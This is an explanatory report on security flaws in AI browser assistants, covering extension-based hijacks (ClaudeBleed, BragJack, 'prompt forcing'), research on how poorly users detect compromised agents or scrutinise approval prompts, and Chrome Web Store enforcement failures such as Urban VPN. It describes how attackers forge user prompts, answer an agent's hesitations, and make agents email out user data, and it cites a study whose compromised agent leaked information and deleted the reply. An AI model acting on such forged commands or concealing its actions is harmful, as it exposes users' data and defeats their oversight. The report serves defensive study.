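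Single-use approvals deal directly with authorisation, but they conflict with the extension's convenient option to approve all of Claude's actions on a site in advance. Such an approval for Gmail could cover a forged request as well as a real one. Claude still has to ask before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters sensitive information into a page, which limits the damage.

Even a single-use approval would not protect a user who saw only the false label "Request feedback". A safer confirmation would name the file and the recipient, taking those details from a source the page's labels can't affect.

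To block the forged click, Manifold suggests that the extension ignore any click the browser marks as coming from a script, a change it says would take one line of code. This would stop the attack as demonstrated, but an extension that can change claude.ai could also relabel the real button and wait for the user to click it. A confirmation in the side panel is better protection because other extensions can't change its wording or press its buttons.

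Users can reduce the risk by running Claude in a browser profile with no other extensions. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts, mainly to limit what Claude can see and do. Chrome also keeps a separate set of extensions for each profile, so if Claude is the only one installed, ClaudeBleed and the forged click would lack the malicious extension they need. ShadowPrompt would still have worked because it needed only a website.

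## BragJack and the assistants in five products

Other companies besides Anthropic have let one of their own web addresses command a browser assistant. The security researcher Gal Weizman found a similar arrangement in Chrome's Gemini panel in 2025, and in 2026 he applied the same idea to four more products, including Claude in Chrome. In each case, an extension put code into a web page that could command the assistant. These were all researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real users, and each required the attacker's extension to be running in the victim's browser already.

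### The Gemini panel in Chrome

The Gemini panel sits beside the page a user is reading and can summarise it, answer questions about it and carry out tasks. The panel shows Google's Gemini web application, which Chrome loads from gemini.google.com, the same address a user can open in an ordinary tab. On October 23, 2025, Unit 42 reported to Google Weizman's finding that an extension could take control of the panel. Google reproduced the attack and released a fix in early January 2026. Weizman described the flaw publicly in March under the name GlicJack, apparently from the initials of "Gemini Live in Chrome". The CVE catalogue, a public register of security flaws, lists it as CVE-2026-0628.

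An extension with the right permissions may change gemini.google.com in a tab, as it may any other site. Browsers give extensions more power than the pages they alter because ad blockers and translation tools could not work otherwise. A page in a tab has few powers itself. It can't search the computer's files, and it has to ask the user before it turns on the camera. An extension that inserts code into the Gemini page could read or change the user's chats there, but it could not use the page to reach the rest of the computer. Unit 42 calls this kind of interference trivial and treats it as normal browser behaviour.

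Chrome gave the same page much more access in the panel than in a tab. The page could read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone, because an assistant needs to see the screen to help with what is on it. But Chrome still let extensions apply their network rules to the page, as they could in a tab. An extension with the declarativeNetRequest permission could use such rules to run its own code inside the panel, with the same access as the page.

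Chrome lets extensions alter web pages but not the browser itself. The panel's content was a web page with the powers of a browser component. Chrome applied the rule for web pages, so extensions could alter it.

Unit 42 demonstrated four things that an ordinary extension could do through the panel:

- It could start the camera and microphone without asking for consent.
- It could reach files and folders on the computer.
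- It could take screenshots of any tab showing a site with an https address.
- It could show a phishing page inside the panel.

The screenshots would have added little, since the extension could already read every site. But an extension's permissions do not normally cover files or the camera, so the objection that extensions are dangerous anyway is weaker here than it is for a fake sidebar. The installation warnings would not have prepared users for this access either, because they describe what an extension may do to web pages and the data on them. The warning for this extension, like the one for an ad blocker, would not have had to mention the microphone.

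Unit 42's parent company sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Google's reproduction of the attack supports the finding, as does the severity score of 8.8 out of 10 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

### One trusted page in command

Forever Security, where Weizman now works, published BragJack in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), the researchers describe each assistant as having a "body" and a "brain". The body is a browser component that can see the screen and take actions, and in some products can also open files or use the camera. The brain is the model, which runs on the vendor's servers and decides what the body does. The body accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome or perplexity.ai in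 Comet.

The user sees a single assistant, but a trusted web page connects the model to a component in the browser. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a flight confirmation in their email. The page sends the request to the model, the model responds with a first command to open the mailbox, and the page passes that command to the component. The component verifies that the command came from the right address, so it opens the mailbox and sends back what it finds.

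Claude in Chrome fits this description less well because people normally type into the extension's own panel, and claude.ai is only a second way to start tasks.

Companies probably build assistants this way because they already have a web application for their chatbot and can update a web page without releasing a new version of the browser. The operators of the 30 fake assistants that LayerX found could also change their interface at any time, because they kept it on a remote server.

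Forever Security's extension needed two common permissions, declarativeNetRequest and permission to change web pages. Loupia (2026), in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, compares them to what users usually grant an ad blocker. Together they let the extension run its code inside the vendor's trusted page and command the assistant's browser component as that page would. The component checked the page's address, but this did not stop the attack because the address was correct, as in ClaudeBleed.

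Attackers can also get code into a trusted page without an extension, through cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw behind ShadowPrompt. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, a study of Comet, Atlas, Edge's Copilot and Brave's Leo by another security vendor, Varonis, explains that such a flaw might let an attacker steal a cookie in an ordinary browser, but can give the attacker control of the whole assistant in an AI browser.

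Extensions are still the easier route. To use cross-site scripting, an attacker first has to find a flaw in the site, which its owner will want to fix. An extension needs no such flaw, because browsers are designed to let extensions change web pages.

### What the extension reached in each product

Forever Security listed six capabilities and recorded which ones its extension obtained in each product. The capabilities were reading local files, using the camera and microphone, controlling the AI agent, taking screenshots, leaking the browsing history, and leaking information from the browser profile. The table combines that list, as The Hacker News published it, with the severity scores, fixes and bounties (payments companies make to people who report flaws).

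| Product | Reached | Not reached | Severity (out of 10) | Fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Files, camera and microphone, browser profile, screenshots | Control of the agent, browsing history | 8.8 | Early January 2026, Chrome 143.0.7499.192 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, files, browser profile, browsing history, screenshots | Camera and microphone | No CVE score | No CVE entry to record one | $7,000 |
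| Edge | Control of the agent | The other five | 4.2 | July 2, 2026, Edge 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | The other five | No CVE score | No CVE entry to record one | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | The other five | No CVE score | No CVE entry to record one | $600 |

The researchers considered Comet the worst case. Perplexity designed it from the start for an AI agent to operate, so the agent had broad powers, and anyone who controlled the agent could read any file on the computer. PleaseFix had also reached local files in Comet, but unlike BragJack, it depended on the model misreading a calendar invitation.

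In Chrome, by contrast, the extension gained access to the camera, the microphone and the user's files, but not control of an agent. Its code used the panel's privileges directly, so the attack did not depend on a model following instructions.

The short entries for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome make those products look safer than they may be. Control of the agent counts as one of six capabilities, but an agent works in the user's signed-in accounts, and what it can reach there varies by user. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that one of the demonstrations made an agent summarise the user's emails and send them to the attacker, which for many people would be a worse loss than a screenshot.

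The "not reached" column also describes only this demonstration. BragJack did not obtain the browsing history from Edge, but Zenity had used a different method to leak private browsing history from Edge's assistant. An attacker who controls an agent can ask it for things, and the table doesn't show how many requests the researchers tried.

The severity scores are a poor guide for a similar reason. Edge's 4.2 is less than half of Chrome's 8.8, although the Edge attack gave control of an agent and the Chrome attack did not. Such scores rate the flaw itself and can't reflect whether a particular user is signed in to a bank, a company's code repository or nothing at all.

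The bounties vary even more. Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic for findings that look alike in the table. Companies set their own rates and rules about what counts as a flaw, so the amounts probably reflect those rules as much as the danger to users. Forever Security put its total at about $20,000, and the individual payments add up to $20,500.

The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, because Google and Microsoft both released fixes under CVE numbers. For the other three products, the details come from Forever Security's own account. The bounties are some confirmation, since companies rarely pay for reports they think are wrong, but a bounty does not show that the company has released a fix. Users of these products also have no CVE number to look up to check whether their version is safe.

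### Whether the user had to click

Press accounts of BragJack conflict on whether the victim had to click anything. The text of The Hacker News' article says that the extension, once installed, could reach each assistant "with a single click", but the table in the same article says that none of the five attacks needed a click. The summary of Loupia's article also describes an attack without a click, and without malicious code. The claim about malicious code is misleading, because the extension worked by running its own code in the vendor's page.

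In Chrome, according to Unit 42's report, the user only had to open Gemini by clicking its button in the browser's title bar. That button was genuine, so "no clicks" is accurate only if it means no clicks on anything the attacker supplied. Zenity used "zero-click" just as loosely for PleaseFix.

The two descriptions of the other four products may be consistent in the same way, with one click to open the assistant and none after that. This is a guess based on the Chrome case, and an extension might be able to open some of these assistants without any click.

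The difference matters mainly to people who don't use the assistant. In Chrome before the fix, the extension couldn't take over the Gemini panel if the user never opened it. People who used Gemini regularly would make the required click anyway, so the attacker only had to wait.

### Prompt forcing

Forever Security calls its method of controlling an agent "prompt forcing". Weizman defines it as an attack in which someone controls the agent's input channel, submits instructions as though they came from the user, and reads the replies to answer any doubts the agent expresses. Man-in-the-Prompt and ClaudeBleed also use forged prompts, but this definition adds a conversation with the agent. LayerX's ClaudeBleed extension could send Claude instructions but not read its answers, so it couldn't respond if Claude asked a question.

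In prompt forcing, the extension supplies the whole request, so it does not have to divert the model from a task the user requested, such as a summary, as prompt injection usually does. Training the model to distrust web content does not help against this or any other forged prompt, because the model receives the prompt as user input.

The model could still judge a request by its content, which is a real but limited defence. It can refuse a few actions that users seldom need, as Claude did with some of LayerX's orders. But most of what an attacker wants is more ordinary. People do ask assistants to summarise their recent email and send the result to someone, and a model that refused every such request would be of little use.

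Asking the user to clarify doesn't help if the attacker answers the question. When Weizman later used prompt forcing on Claude's desktop program, Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar software package, but went ahead after another message, written as if from the user, reassured it. A more cautious model might have asked again, but the attacker could have answered with one more message, and every genuine user with an unusual request would also have had to answer the extra question.

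In Chrome, the extension's code used the panel's access to the camera and files directly, without going through Gemini, so the model's training made no difference.

The fix therefore has to be made in the software around the model. Trent attributes all five findings to poor isolation between extensions and powerful AI agents. A company that makes its own browser can improve that isolation by blocking extensions from altering the assistant's page when the page loads with special powers. Extensions could still alter the same page in a tab, so ad blockers and translation tools would work as before. Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera could all do this.

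Anthropic has less control because Claude in Chrome is an extension in Google's browser. If BragJack reached Claude through claude.ai in an ordinary tab, as the earlier attacks did, then Chrome worked as designed when it let another extension change that page. Anthropic can't block such changes and can only limit the requests claude.ai can send to Claude. The newsletter article *open sesame* reports that LayerX took three hours to get past Anthropic's first attempt, the partial fix for ClaudeBleed in May 2026.

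Better isolation would do nothing to prevent prompt injection. Even if no extension can touch an assistant's trusted page, the assistant still has to read emails, comments and calendar invitations written by strangers, and it still depends on the model to recognise that strangers wrote them.

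## Why users do not notice

If neither the browser nor the model stops an attack, the user has to notice it. The user can do so when choosing an extension, accepting its permissions, using the assistant or approving an action. The main studies of how users choose extensions and accept permissions predate AI browsers. Most measurements of the other two stages come from simulated agents, recordings and coding agents, so they apply to browser assistants only by analogy.

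### Choosing an extension

A store page shows an extension's name, description, screenshots, ratings, reviews and number of users. Mozilla's *How do people decide whether or not to get a browser extension?* (2018) describes two studies of how people use this information. In one, just under 7,500 visitors to Mozilla's extension store answered a survey. Almost half relied on the description, and many used ratings, reviews and user numbers. In the other, nine people thought aloud while they looked for an extension. Eight of them checked figures like these before installing anything, and took them as a sign that the extension was good and safe. They also considered the name important, but found some names too vague to help.

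Mozilla did not test whether anyone could tell a fake extension from a genuine one, but an attacker can supply most of what these people relied on, including the name and description. The AITOPIA copies showed that an extension with many users can still be unsafe. Developers can also influence the ratings. DomainTools studied a group of extensions promoted through about 20 linked websites and found that all of them filtered out bad reviews, as "DeepSeek AI Chat" did.

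People also look outside the store. About 41% of Mozilla's respondents had used an article on the web, and 16% had used a recommendation from a friend or colleague. These sources are better evidence if they lead to the right listing, but they can do harm if someone reads praise of a well-known assistant, searches the store for it and picks a copy with a similar name.

### Accepting the permissions

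When a user clicks to install an extension, the browser shows a dialogue that lists what the extension may do. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 353 people who used extensions. Most lived in Europe, their average age was 28, and many had a background in computing. Only 35% remembered seeing Chrome's dialogue or one like it.

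The survey asked whether an installed ad blocker could read the passwords a user enters on websites. It can, if it has the usual access to every site, but only about one person in ten said so. Another 40% said it could not, and the rest did not know. Yet when later asked what extensions in general could do, 54% said that one could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. Many people evidently knew of the danger but did not connect it with an ad blocker, which 85% of them used. They seem to have judged an extension's powers by its purpose. Someone who installs an AI sidebar to summarise articles may likewise not consider that it can read their bank's website.

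The researchers then showed each person the dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and repeated the questions. They scored answers about five things the extension could do, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong one. Before people saw a dialogue, the average score was 1.69 out of 5. Afterwards it was 2.60 for those who saw Chrome's, 2.16 for Firefox's and 1.29 for Safari's, even though only Safari's mentioned passwords and credit cards. The wording matters, but a more explicit warning does not always work better.

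These people read the dialogue for a survey, whereas someone installing an extension wants to start using it. Kariryaa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on phone apps, in which 17% of people paid attention to permissions during installation. Nobody has shown that the figure is the same for browser extensions.

### How far the usual advice goes

Security guides usually tell people to check an extension's permissions, ratings and publisher. Checking permissions can expose a mismatch, such as a calculator that asks to read every website, but it is much less useful for an AI sidebar, which needs that access to work. Kariryaa and colleagues reported that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions asked for access to all websites. In a far larger collection, *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found that 35.2% of extensions declared broad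 access to sites.

A user who refused all such requests would have avoided the AITOPIA copies, but would also have had to give up nearly all of the most popular extensions. That user could still install a harmful extension that asks for access to a single site. For example, LayerX's ClaudeBleed demonstration used access to claude.ai to reach the user's email and files elsewhere.

Searching for the publisher's name can also mislead users, as it would have with the AITOPIA copies. Starting on the company's own website and following its link to the store is safer. This would defeat most imitations, but not an attacker who later takes over the genuine extension. People may also feel little need to check. On a five-point scale, participants in the 2021 survey rated their confidence in extension developers at 2.87, slightly below the 3.17 they gave the makers of their browser. Kariryaa and colleagues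 suspect that people's trust in the browser extends to whatever its store offers.

All of this advice also depends on the extension staying the same after the user installs it. Several malicious extensions behaved well at first and became malicious in a later update. Having fewer extensions and running the assistant in a separate browser profile protect users better because neither requires them to spot the bad extension.

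### What the user sees while the assistant works

In the researchers' demonstrations, users saw few signs of the attack because it took place behind a spoiler tag, inside a convincing copy of the sidebar or in a background tab.

A user could compare each of the assistant's steps with the original request, but only if the product shows the steps and the user watches them. People delegate a task so that they can do something else. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found in tests on four models that an injection can leave no trace in the final answer if the agent returns to the user's task after following the attacker's instructions.

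Even people who do their own browsing are poor at telling who put something on a page. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative pop-ups and offers to websites and interviewed participants before revealing the changes. Participants generally thought the additions were part of the original websites. No AI agent was involved, but malicious extensions that change a page rely on users making the same assumption.

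### People supervising an agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are You Sure?* whether people notice when an agent is working for someone else. They gave 303 people simulated agents that were already compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. In the email task, the agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the reply. The instructions stressed getting the work done, to avoid putting people on their guard.

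Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing. They also recorded who could describe the attack correctly.

| Warning | Noticed something | Described the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | Between the other two |
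| An alert that stopped the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Most participants noticed nothing on any of the paper's counts, but the exact figures are uncertain. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, so the percentages may refer to tasks rather than people. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, one almost equal and the other with 183 people in the first group and 60 in each of the others. Every task contained an attack, so the study did not measure how many people would have called an agent's work unusual when there was no attack.

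The interrupting alert helped most where people could easily check the output. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert in the web search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task. In the email task, which most resembles the attacks on browser assistants, users would have had to search a mailbox to find out what was wrong, and the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

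Technical knowledge did not seem to help. With only the notice at the start, 6.8% of people with advanced technical expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI also did about as well as people who did not feel sure.

People who missed the attack despite repeated reminders or alerts often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These users took the warning system as proof that the product was protecting them.

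*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how people supervised OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent. The study used dark patterns rather than prompt injection. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip ahead to reject what Operator was doing.

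People avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, the share who avoided boxes ticked in advance rose from 33% to 80%. One reason for the improvement was that people were cautious and often stopped a task when Operator did something they did not expect. Operator also asked for confirmation before some sensitive steps, and people almost always examined those requests.

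However, the same people were less aware of the dark patterns when they supervised the agent. They followed its path through the page, paid less attention to everything else, and tended to accept what it did unless something surprised them. The improvement may not carry over to prompt injection, because hidden instructions, unlike dark patterns, are not visible to someone who looks.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people tried four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve people's interventions as much once something had gone wrong. People also had to recognise that a risky moment needed their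 judgement, and having a stop button did not ensure that they would.

### Approving an action

The largest measurements of how people respond to confirmations come from Claude Code, a programming agent, rather than from Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

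Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session fits habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. But it could also occur because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations.

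Other research on programmers makes habituation more plausible. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this could be justified trust in agents that had done well, but the reviewers who increased their approvals most also tended to cut their comments most. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

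Some users turn off permission prompts, and others see prompts that don't explain what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases that ended badly, they cannot show how often either situation leads to damage.

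Most people who use a browser assistant are not programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and 7 went beyond them.

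The first group decided on every action. For the second group, a model approved eight actions by itself and left the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, to the user. The third group first chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved an unnecessary action when the assistant asked.

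| Unnecessary action | User decided on everything | Model screened actions first | User made rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
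| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and were the strictest. The third group did worse even though it saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average instead of 18, so fatigue alone does not explain the result. People in this group chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules seldom decided a request for them, and they then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Perhaps having made rules led them to assume that the worst requests would not reach them, much as warnings reassured Li's participants.

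The third column leaves out people who had banned that kind of action and might have refused it. Even with the bans included, the third group blocked only 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the first. Yan also recruited some of the third group later than the rest, so the comparison was not fully random. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

No attacker was involved, and every prompt described its action truthfully. An attacker would try to make a request look like part of the task, which could raise the approval rate. The rate might be lower if real money and messages were at stake.

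### Better warnings and confirmations

A prompt is more useful if it tells people what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing, and technical users can judge a command's text but most others can't. Yan's prompts stated the recipient, the amount or the data in plain language, and people who saw a prompt for every action refused 60% of the unnecessary actions. That is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the tasks and the people differed too much to attribute the gap to the wording alone.

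Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each action may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot an attack, since they may reject a plan because they want the work done another way. An attack can also begin after the user has approved the plan, when the assistant opens a page or an email that neither of them has seen.

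Yan's results are a reason for caution about reducing the number of prompts, the most obvious remedy for habituation. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports similar caution with simulations in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The approvers in those simulations were programs and AI models, and how quickly they became more likely to approve was an assumption.

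## What store review and extension permissions have stopped

Store review and permission limits can protect users who don't notice an attack. A store can reject a malicious extension before users can install it, and a browser can block an installed extension from reading sites it has no permission to access. Neither stops attacks that hide instructions in a web page or an email, because those attacks don't need an extension.

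### How the Chrome Web Store reviews an extension

Developers submit each new extension, and each new version, to Google for review before publishing it. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* describes a mix of automated and manual checks that applies to every developer, regardless of experience or number of users. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Reviewers look more closely at new developers, new extensions, large code changes and requests for dangerous permissions, such as access to every site. They must also verify that the extension needs each permission it requests. Developers may compress their code but not deliberately obscure it.

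According to Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, Google automatically reviews every new item and manually reviews those that pose a greater risk to users. A routine update to a popular extension may therefore reach millions of people after only an automatic check.

Google also reviews extensions after publication, either periodically or for a particular reason, such as a complaint from a user. What happens next depends on how serious the violation is:

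| Violation | The store listing | Copies that people have already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Stays up while the developer fixes the problem, usually within 7 to 30 days | Keep working |
| More serious | Disappears at once, but can return if a corrected version passes review | Keep working for several weeks; Chrome then disables them and tells users, who can turn them back on |
| Malware, or deception meant to evade review | Disappears at once | Stop working on every device, and users cannot turn them back on |

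An ordinary removal from the store therefore does not immediately protect people who already have the extension, and Chrome does not tell them about it at first. This fits Malwarebytes' warning that users still had to uninstall the fake Perplexity extension themselves after Google removed it.

### Rules on impersonation and AI services

Google's *Program Policies* forbid developers from pretending to be someone else or falsely claiming that another company made or endorsed their product. They also ban misleading titles and icons, and lists of brand names that serve only to attract searches. A developer may not use related accounts to publish several extensions that do the same thing. These rules already covered the AITOPIA copies, the fake Perplexity extension and the 30 fake assistants that LayerX found, so those extensions reached users because enforcement was weak.

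The impersonation rule is hard to enforce from the listing alone. A genuine sidebar that works with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek can truthfully name all three in its title, as AITOPIA's imitators did. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to find out who the developer is and whether they copied someone else's product.

Another rule bars extensions from sending messages for a user without letting the user confirm the content and recipients. It is one of the spam rules, so Google probably had emails and social media posts in mind, but sending a forged prompt could also violate it. Walton (2026), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced a more specific ban on extensions designed to get round the safety guardrails or usage restrictions of AI services. Google began enforcing it on August 1, 2026. An extension that gave Claude orders and supplied its own approvals, as LayerX's did in the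 ClaudeBleed demonstration, would very likely qualify. The ban gives Google a clear reason to remove such an extension, but someone has to detect it first.

### What Manifest V3 changed

Manifest V3 prevents extensions from running code they download after installation. It also prevents most extensions from holding up each network request while their own code decides whether to block or change it. Those extensions have to use declarativeNetRequest instead, so developers had to rewrite or replace many ad blockers.

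With the right permissions, an extension can still run content scripts on every site, read cookies and observe network requests. It can also display a web page from its developer's server, as the 30 fake assistants did. The network rules can also be misused. The fake Perplexity extension used them to hide its theft of searches, and BragJack used them to get inside an assistant's trusted page.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records that Chrome disabled extensions built for its previous platform, Manifest V2, on July 24, 2025, and gives August 31, 2026 as the date for removing the last of them from the store. 9to5Google notes that copies still installed can no longer receive updates. This blocks malicious updates but also security fixes. Microsoft is also phasing out Manifest V2 in its Edge browser. On August 7, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the next phase and reported that 95%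 of the most popular Manifest V2 extensions in its store had already moved off the old platform.

Most of the extension attacks in 2025 and 2026 abused access that Manifest V3 allows. Its ban on remote code still makes review more useful, because reviewers can read the code that will run, though they may not recognise what it does.

### What the badges certify

Until 2026, the best-known mark of approval in the Chrome Web Store was the "Featured" badge. Google gave it to extensions that followed its technical best practices and offered a good user experience and design, after members of the Chrome team had evaluated each one by hand. The badge reassured users, and it could also attract more of them by raising an extension's position in search results.

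Google could later withdraw the badge. In *Featured Badge Removed. Can't understand why* (Dewde, 2025), a developer complained of losing it without having changed anything. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, replied that the company reviews extensions periodically and generally does not explain these decisions. He added that the reason might be that the extension asked for access to every site, apparently without needing it.

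Google automatically gives a second badge, "Established Publisher", to developers who have verified their identity and followed its rules for at least a few months, according to its *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*. Nearly 75% of all extensions come from developers who qualify, so the badge does little to single out the safest ones. It also doesn't show that the developer is the company named in the extension's title, so a verified developer can still publish an extension that sounds like Perplexity's.

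Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* on August 20 that Google would end the Featured badge later in the year, explaining that higher standards across the store had made it less meaningful. Google now wants people to treat an extension's rating as the strongest sign of quality, and gives more weight to recent reviews. But Google does not verify that ratings are authentic, and even honest reviewers cannot rate behavior they don't see.

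### Urban VPN

Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that routes a user's browsing through another server to hide their location. On July 9, 2025, its developer, Urban Cyber Security, released an update that copied users' conversations with AI models. Koi Security, the company that found ShadowPrompt, discovered this while searching for extensions that could read AI chats and published its findings on December 15. By then the extension had 6 million users in Chrome, an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 and a Featured badge.

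The extension collected real users' prompts and the models' replies on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sent them to the company's servers. It did this even when the VPN was disconnected, and users had no setting to stop it. Three related extensions, one of them an ad blocker, contained the same code. Together, the four had just over 8 million users in the Chrome and Edge stores, although some of them may never have used an AI chatbot in that browser.

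Anyone who had installed Urban VPN before July had approved a tool for hiding their location. Chrome and Edge then installed the new version without asking again, and according to Koi, existing users never saw the developer's revised consent screen. A permission specifies which sites and browser features an extension may use, but not for what purpose. An extension that may read a page to block dangerous links can use the same permission to copy a conversation from that page.

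New users saw a consent screen, but it did not disclose every use of their data. It listed "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed to protect them. The store listing advertised an "AI protection" feature that warned people before they sent personal details to a chatbot, but turning it off did not stop the collection. Only the privacy policy disclosed that the company also used the prompts for marketing analytics. The policy also said the company shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, which trades in information about people.

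Koi sells protection against extensions like these, but the developer admits in the privacy policy to collecting prompts and replies, which supports Koi's central finding. Koi's claim that advertisers bought the conversations is less certain. Antipov (2026) notes in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* that nobody has publicly established how much data reached other companies or on what terms.

Google's rules bar developers from selling user data to data brokers, but let them transfer data when an extension's main purpose requires it. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes an anonymous researcher who in January 2025 accused BiScience and its partners of exploiting this exception by adding features that appeared to need people's browsing history, so that they could justify collecting it. "AI protection" would fit that pattern, though this doesn't prove why the developer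 added it.

### Where the review of Urban VPN failed

Koi argues that someone at Google must have reviewed the extension before giving it the badge, and either missed the code or saw no problem with it. But that review may have happened before the code was added. An older copy of the Chrome Web Store listing for *Urban VPN Proxy*, from when it had 4 million users and about 44,000 ratings, already shows the badge. The extension had 58,000 ratings when Koi published its report, so Google may well have awarded the badge before July 2025.

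If so, the failure was in the checks that should have followed. The July update had to pass review, and the extension kept its badge for five more months. The remote code rule could not have helped, because the developer had put the code in the package, with a separate script for each AI service. Any reviewer could have read it. Google's policies also listed VPNs among the products it did not feature. That list may have applied only to promotion on the store's own pages, but it makes the badge harder to explain.

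Soon after Koi published its report, Google removed the Featured badge, and a day later, on December 18, all four extensions were gone from its store. Microsoft also removed its badges, and the extensions were gone from the Edge store by December 23. Koi could not tell whether Google had removed the extensions or the developer had withdrawn them, because the store shows the same result in both cases.

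Urban VPN later returned to the Chrome Web Store under its original identifier, with a version dated February 12, 2026, and another update in May. Its new description no longer mentions AI protection, but still says that the extension sends the addresses of visited pages to the company for security analysis. The listing can't show whether the developer has removed the code that collected AI chats. The extension's return suggests that Google did not class it as malware, since Google disables malware permanently. Its rating was still 4.7, so users who checked the rating, as Google now recommends, would not have learned about the episode from it.

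In November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were investigating claims on behalf of users in California. A federal court there registered a proposed class action against the developer on December 3. Antipov reports that the plaintiff accuses the developer of secretly intercepting private conversations and profiting from them. The developer denies collecting conversations secretly.

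Since August 2026, Google has allowed extensions to collect only data that is strictly necessary for their stated purpose, and has required developers to disclose all collection prominently. Developers must also tell existing users if they later change how they handle data. Under these rules, a mention in the privacy policy would not have been enough for Urban VPN. But the developer still has to make the disclosure, and Chrome does not ask the user for a new approval. Since November 2025, new Firefox extensions have had to declare in their manifest what personal data they collect. Firefox shows the declaration at installation, but it also relies on the developer to tell the truth.

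### How long malicious extensions survive

The best measurements of how long rule-breaking extensions stay in the Chrome Web Store are somewhat old. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found that such extensions stayed up for months or even years, and that 86% of them closely resembled items the store had already vetted. Comparing each submission with earlier ones might catch many of them. Google still missed the identical copy of "Gemini AI Sidebar" in 2025.

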